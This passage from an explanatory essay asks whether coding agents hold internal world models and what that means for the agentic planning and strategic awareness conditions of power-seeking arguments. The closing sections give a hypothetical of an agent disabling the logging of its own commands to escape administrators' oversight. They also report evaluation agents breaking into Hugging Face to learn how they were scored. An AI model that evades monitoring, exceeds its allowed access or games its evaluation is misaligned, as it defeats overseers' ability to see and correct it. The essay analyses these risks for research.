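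Agents that used the predictor performed up to 22.1% better on average than the same agents without it, and spent less time on real runs. But the predictor had trained on almost 500,000 runs from the same 17 tasks, so it might do much worse on a new task. The result also depends on a search procedure the researchers designed. Unlike the models in the Sokoban experiment, the agent could not ignore its simulator.

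### Simulators that language models write

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary program. Running the program applies its rules exactly, so it won't lose its place after 64 steps as CWM did, and any mistakes come from the rules themselves.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model turn a game's written rules and some recorded play into Python. (Despite the title, the work is unrelated to Meta's CWM.) *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main functions that such a program needs. In tic-tac-toe, they would work as follows:

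| Function | What it returns in tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|
| `get_current_player` | Whose turn it is |
| `get_legal_actions` | The empty squares |
| `apply_action` | The board after a player marks a chosen square |
| `get_rewards` | Who has won, once the game is over |
| `get_observations` | What each player can see, which here is the whole board |

`apply_action` is the transition function M(s, a) written as code. Unlike an execution trace, it can take any legal action from the same state.

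An older method called Monte Carlo tree search, not the language model, chooses the moves. It uses these functions to try out many continuations from the current position, tracks how each one turns out, and devotes more of its tries to moves that have done well so far. In games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the language model also writes a function that produces guesses about what the player can't see.

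In the original study, this combination played better than a language model that chose moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and found the same result. But it also found that a simulator can pass the test Lehrach and colleagues use, which checks its predictions on randomly played games, and still lead to losing play.

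Suppose a simulator leaves out a rule that matters in one of every thousand positions that random play reaches. It would still predict 99.9% of random moves correctly. But if the missing rule makes a losing move look like a winning one, a search for the strongest moves will choose that move whenever it's available. An agent that plans with a model can therefore favor actions whose results the model gets wrong, which makes average accuracy a less reliable guide to how well the agent will do.

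### Whether capable agents need a written simulator

In these board games, the language model is given the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games, gives the agent no instructions, so the agent has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov used 25 of these games to test whether a coding agent does better if it must write its theory of the game as a working program. The experiment finished in July 2026.

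The study compared four variants of one agent. The text variant kept a written description of how the game works. The simulator variant also had to maintain a program that simulated the game and planned moves. A third variant received regular prompts to simplify its program, for example by replacing special cases with general rules. The checking variant received those prompts too, along with a fixed program structure and tools that replayed all its past moves in the simulator. In these replays, every cell of the predicted 64-by-64 screen had to match what the agent had seen.

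The scores below are out of 100. They depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
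| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. The checking variant scored highest in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text variant, weighted by price. The choice of model and effort affected the score more than the choice of variant. The average score across variants rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest, while the variants' averages across settings ranged only from 50 to 58.

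Small differences in the table mean little, because each agent played each game once. In one game, the checking variant scored 100 with GPT-5.4 at extra high effort but 5 with the stronger GPT-5.5 at the same effort. A difference that large in one game changes the 25-game average by almost 4 points. The checking variant's lead is also hard to attribute to checking alone, because that variant came with a ready-made program structure.

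An updated version of the agent scored much higher with the later GPT-5.6 Sol. At the model's maximum effort, the text variant completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, taking 41% fewer actions than the human players. The checking variant scored 98.8 but used more than three times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 came out after the games were public, so its training data may include material about them.

So a capable agent can play these games well without maintaining a simulator, but it may not have done all its predicting internally. The text variant could still write and run short Python scripts, and it kept its description of the rules in a file. The experiment also measured scores rather than how each agent chose its moves. Testing a variant that can't run code would help show how much the agent can work out in its own reasoning.

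### Whether an outside model counts as the agent's own

Li, Wang and colleagues call a language model that writes a simulator the author, and use "world model" only for the program together with whatever runs it. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model's internal abilities, the tools that developers build around it, and the code that the agent creates while it works. By this division, CWM's predictions about its test strings come from the model's internal abilities, the predictor in *MLE-World* is a developer-built tool, and the simulators in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment are the agent's own code.

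None of the outside models supports the representation claim or the use claim, because both claims are about program state inside the network. If a Python process stores the value of y, the language model's activations don't need to contain it.

Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning is broader, and a language model, a simulator and a search algorithm could meet it together. The game-playing system of Lehrach and colleagues plans with a model of the game, comparing moves by their predicted results and choosing the one that best serves its objective, even though the language model inside it never picks a move. The system still lacks strategic awareness, as does AlphaGo.

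Some outside models can reasonably be treated as the agent's own, just as a person who plans with a spreadsheet is still the one planning. An agent in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment works out the rules from what it observes, writes them as a program, corrects the program when it fails and decides when to run it. To write a correct simulator from observations alone, the language model must have worked out the rules at some point, even if it doesn't keep them in its activations afterwards.

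The case that a language model models its environment is weaker when developers supply the predictor and decide when the agent consults it, as in *MLE-World*. Developers could replace that predictor without changing the language model that writes the programs. The whole system does the planning, so tests of the language model alone could miss it.

The model's location also affects how easily people can check it. Developers can read and run a simulator to find out what the agent expects to happen, which is much harder with activations. But deleting the simulator might not stop the agent from planning. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents that weren't required to maintain a simulator often did just as well.

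## Whether accurate prediction or competent action implies a world model

An agent that does well without a written simulator may or may not have a model of its environment inside the network. Two arguments for such a model are based on behaviour alone, one on accurate prediction and the other on competent action.

The argument from prediction joins the prediction, representation and use claims into a chain and adds a fourth step:

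1. A model predicts execution correctly on programs and inputs it has not seen. Tests with new inputs, new names and longer runs can show this.
2. The best explanation is an internal program state that the model updates by rules. To show this, researchers have to rule out shortcuts, then alter the state and check that the predictions change to match.
3. An agent uses that state to choose its actions. The same kind of intervention would have to change which edit or command the agent picks.
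4. The state covers enough of the world for plans that matter. This takes evidence about how well the agent predicts people and organisations, which programs can't supply.

Spiess and colleagues found good evidence for the first step, for short functions, when they gave Gemini 3 Pro altered inputs. The later steps are much harder to establish. But the conclusion could still be true even if the argument has a gap, because an agent could understand institutions very well and still be poor at tracing Python.

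### How accurate next steps can hide an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model keeps track of its surroundings, even though a model that didn't might be expected to go wrong soon. The paper studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. Researchers often test a model of such a world by checking whether its next move is legal.

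Their simplest counterexample is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, the columns are hardly ever full, so a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A better test has to check sequences of moves, not just the next one. If one column has room for three more discs on one board and four on another, the next move there is legal on both. Only dropping four discs in that column distinguishes the boards. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some sequence of moves distinguishes any two distinct states, but that sequence may be long.

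Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test gives a model two different sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are legal from only one of those states.

They tried these tests on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some of the routes used start and end points from real taxi rides. After training, they also replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the driver had met a detour. The destination always remained reachable.

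| Routes in training | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Passes compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, distances varied | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random routes | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

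The model in the first row found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points. But when there was a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, nearly a third of its routes became invalid.

The model trained on random routes is harder to interpret. It did almost perfectly on the distinction test but failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its directions, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they corrupted directions from the real map at the same error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so scattered errors don't explain the impossible streets. But the model still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were replaced, so by that measure its incoherent map was good enough for quite a hard version of the task.

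Some of the low scores may also reflect how the models were trained. A model trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a low probability to a legal but roundabout turn, which would lower its score on the distinction test. This training less obviously explains failures on the compression test, because two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination share the same best continuation.

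The probe column shows that a linear probe could read the current intersection from all three models, including the two that performed worst on detours. Finding the current state in a model's activations, as in the studies described earlier, is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the rules correctly.

### How far the taxi result applies to code

In the factorial function f, the line that runs next depends on i and b but not on y. A model could therefore predict which line of f runs next at every step without any record of y, much as the random Connect-4 player makes legal moves without looking at the board.

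Predicting CWM's traces requires more than predicting legal turns, because the traces give the value of every local variable. A model that gets every value right at every step has predicted the function's whole local state, whereas a legal turn reveals very little about where a taxi is. So the gap Vafa and colleagues found between accurate prediction and a world model should be narrower for full execution traces than for directions. It remains wide for output prediction, because many different internal procedures can produce the same answer.

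Researchers could easily build a compression test for code by writing two programs that reach the same values by different routes and then run the same remaining lines. A model that updates a program state should do equally well on both. Some results already described look like failures of this kind. GPT-5.2 did much worse on CRUXEval functions after Spiess and colleagues rewrote them without changing what they do, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on programs with loops than on the same commands written out in full.

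### Planets, forces and a reply

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later asked how a model learns something new. Someone who understands a system can work out a lot about it from a few examples. A trained network that has learned how the system works should do the same, so the way it generalises from a small amount of extra training should reveal what it has learned.

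They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted the model's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them nonsense, and some left out the distance altogether. When they gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the method could have found it.

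Models trained on the game Othello and then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They seemed to have kept only what they needed to predict the next move, rather than the full board. A model trained only on program outputs could similarly keep whatever usually determines the output and drop the other variables.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the training set-up was at fault in the planetary experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate measure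 of distance, a network has little chance of finding a law that depends on the square of the distance.

Liu and colleagues gave transformers plain coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These models fitted an ellipse to a planet's whole path and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers also limited the models to the last few positions, they found representations of Newtonian forces in them.

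This is a good reply to anyone who thinks transformers can't learn such laws, but Vafa's claim was more modest. In an interview for MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explained that the team was asking whether models had already progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could. Liu's results also support the view that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network has a world model, since a network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can both predict orbits well.

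Execution traces partly resemble the set-up that worked, because the next program state depends only on the current state and line, and a trace keeps most of that information nearby. This gives some reason to expect a model trained on traces to learn rules for single steps, but the reason doesn't apply to a model trained mainly on finished code.

### From competent action to a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can therefore act intelligently by sensing and responding, without representing its surroundings. A coding agent that runs tests instead of predicting their results fits this description well.

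In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with sufficiently general abilities must learn a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the full state, and that every state is reachable from every other.

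The agent receives goals made of sub-goals, such as reaching state s, taking action a there, and arriving in state s′. A goal can also be a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

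Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the agent handles goals of depth 101 and does at least half as well as the best possible agent, so δ = 0.5. If P is 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If P is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice P. So an imperfect agent may know very little about rare events.

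The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a coding agent can run an unreliable test that passes 30% of the time. A researcher gives it a goal, which it meets if it presses button A and then sees at most r passes in ten runs of the test, or if it presses button B and then sees more than r. The button it presses first shows which outcome it is betting on.

| r | Chance of at most r passes (A) | Chance of more than r passes (B) | Better choice |
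|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The best possible agent switches from B to A at r = 3, so the researcher estimates a probability of 0.3, or 3 passes out of 10, without the agent having to state one. With δ = 0.4, a weaker agent would also be allowed to press A at r = 2, because 38% is slightly more than 0.6 × 62%, and the researcher would then estimate 0.2. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole transition function.

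The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. To choose the repair most likely to pass the next test run, an agent only has to rank the repairs, and the ranking doesn't reveal how likely each one is to pass.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough for this recovery in practice, at least in an environment this small.

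### What the theorem leaves open

The goals in the proof amount to questions about the environment. This is clearest for ordinary programs, where every transition has a probability of 0 or 1 and the error bound shrinks to zero. For example, on the third pass through the loop in f, y = 2 and i = 2. An agent could have the goal of pressing A if the next line makes y equal 6, or B if it makes y equal 5. Any agent with a failure rate below 100% has to press A. Pressing A answers an output-prediction question, so the theorem's assumption of competence already includes the prediction claim.

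Full observability is a less serious problem than it first seems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. Without this limit, an agent could choose between the two buttons by flipping a coin, which would reveal nothing.

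Cifuentes admits that the extension is odd. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. The agent also faces no penalty for taking a long time, so it can use its knowledge only in its first choice and then wander at random until it has met the conditions. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing the transitions.

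The main limitation for the representation and use claims is that a researcher can extract a model from an agent that never uses one. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that such a table has a world model, for the same reason they deny that the tic-tac-toe table has one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

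They add that the model must be in the agent's activations, since the activations determine its choices. That is true only in a loose sense, because the estimate of 0.3 for the unreliable test came from comparing the agent's choices across several values of r. A network could make each of those choices by a separate rule without representing 0.3.

Richens and colleagues also criticise experiments that intervene on activations. They think it risks circularity to infer a world model from behaviour that changes consistently with the altered state, because an agent that responds this way must already have a causal model. But researchers who alter y inside a network and see its answer change to match have observed the consistency, not assumed it. The theorem cannot replace such an experiment as a test of the use claim.

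### How far long software tasks meet the theorem's conditions

The best-known measure of coding agents' competence is the time horizon, which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is probably out of date, because METR reports that model capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

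An agent would struggle to finish tasks that take skilled people hours if it only repeated memorised fixes, because it has to cope with unfamiliar code, recover from its own mistakes and keep many changes consistent. Finishing such tasks is strong evidence of general competence at software, but it falls well short of what the theorem requires.

The theorem requires a performance guarantee for every goal up to a given depth, whereas a time horizon is an average over a sample of tasks. An agent with a 50% success rate might fail every task of one kind. A task's length in hours also doesn't determine its depth. A five-hour task might consist of a few difficult decisions or hundreds of easy ones, and it is unlikely to require the same transition ten times, as the bets in the proof do.

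The environments also differ. A repository has too many possible states to test one by one, and an agent sees only the files it opens. Some of its actions, such as deleting a file that has no backup, can't be undone, so the agent can't get from every state to every other. A coding agent can also run its code and react to the result. In the proof, the agent can observe results too, but it must make its first choice before seeing them, which software tasks seldom require.

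### The best case on each side

Proponents of an internal model can point out that exact answers on new programs are hard to produce without one, because the possible strings and lists are countless and no collection of surface patterns seems likely to cover them. Small networks also learn to track state when their training requires it. Siems and colleagues trained an extended DeltaNet that did so, and one of the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2024, trained on synthetic games, did well on both of their sequence tests.

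Proponents can also argue from robustness. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition behind an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent keeps achieving its goal while other people change the conditions, it must have learned how those conditions affect the result. Proponents can apply this to coding agents, which now succeed in a great many repositories, each with its own conditions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which finds the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, notes that such a model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

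Sceptics can answer that each of these successes could have another cause, and that researchers keep finding such causes when they look. The taxi models scored very well, but their map included streets that can't exist. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a group of seating puzzles, but it treated two sets of clues with the same solutions as equivalent only 21% of the time. In Meta's training experiment, much better simulation of Python didn't measurably change how many issues an agent fixed. An agent that can run its code also has less need to predict what the code will do.

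Sceptics have a stronger case against the claim that models use an internal representation of program execution than against the claim that they have one. A model that predicts the outputs of new programs without writing out its steps probably tracks their execution internally to some extent, even if the tracking is patchy. There is much less reason to think that this tracking determines which edit a coding agent makes.

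### Two readings of agentic planning

Carlsmith's condition, that a system makes and carries out plans using models of the world, can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, a system qualifies if describing it as a planner is the best way to predict its behaviour. On the strong reading, it must contain a model of the world and search over it, comparing the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

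Today's best coding agents plausibly meet the weak reading within software. Someone who assumes that an agent is trying to make the tests pass can predict much of what it will do in a repository neither of them has seen. The main rival description, that the agent imitates programmers, usually predicts the same actions because programmers also plan.

Imitation and planning should lead to different choices when a bug's usual fix would fail for a reason visible in the code. Researchers could give an agent many such bugs without letting it run anything. An imitator should tend to make the usual fix, while a planner should notice the problem and do something else. Success would support the weak reading, but it wouldn't show how the agent reached its choice.

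The theorem by Richens and colleagues fits the weak reading, since it covers only choices and not what produces them. The strong reading needs evidence from inside the system, or from a simulator and search procedure that people can inspect. Long time horizons and accurate traces can't provide that evidence for the networks behind coding agents.

The choice of reading affects what to expect in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that might gain power in ways their developers never intended. A system that searches over a good model can find such a way by working out that it would succeed. A system that relies on many learned habits may behave like a planner only in familiar situations. But if it still behaves like one across a wide enough range of new situations, whether it searches internally makes little difference to the people affected.

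### Why modelling an interpreter is not strategic awareness

Suppose an agent works on a server that logs its commands. With a model of the command shell, the agent can predict that a certain command will stop the logging. To recognise this as a way of gaining power, it also has to predict that the administrators will lose sight of what it does, how soon they will notice, and what they will do then, none of which follows from the rules of a programming language.

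In their survey, Li, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish digital worlds, which deployed software governs, from social worlds, which depend on people's behaviour, preferences and cooperation. They put CWM in the digital group and note that recording program traces takes few resources, but the resulting data about code does not generalise beyond it.

People are also harder to model than Python, whose rules stay the same however often an agent relies on them. An administrator who has been misled once will probably check more carefully next time, so the agent's own actions would change the probabilities that the theorem assumes are fixed.

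Coding agents may still have strategic awareness. The language models inside them were trained on a great deal of text about people, companies and governments, and could have learned about power from it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents apparently took account of a process that people had set up to judge them, which goes beyond modelling an interpreter but is much narrower than understanding what power over people would make possible.

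Tests of strategic awareness therefore have to vary the facts about people while keeping the code the same. In the server example, researchers could tell one agent that an administrator reads the log every hour and another that nobody reads it. The command that stops the logging does the same thing in both cases, so a model of the shell alone would not lead the two agents to act differently.
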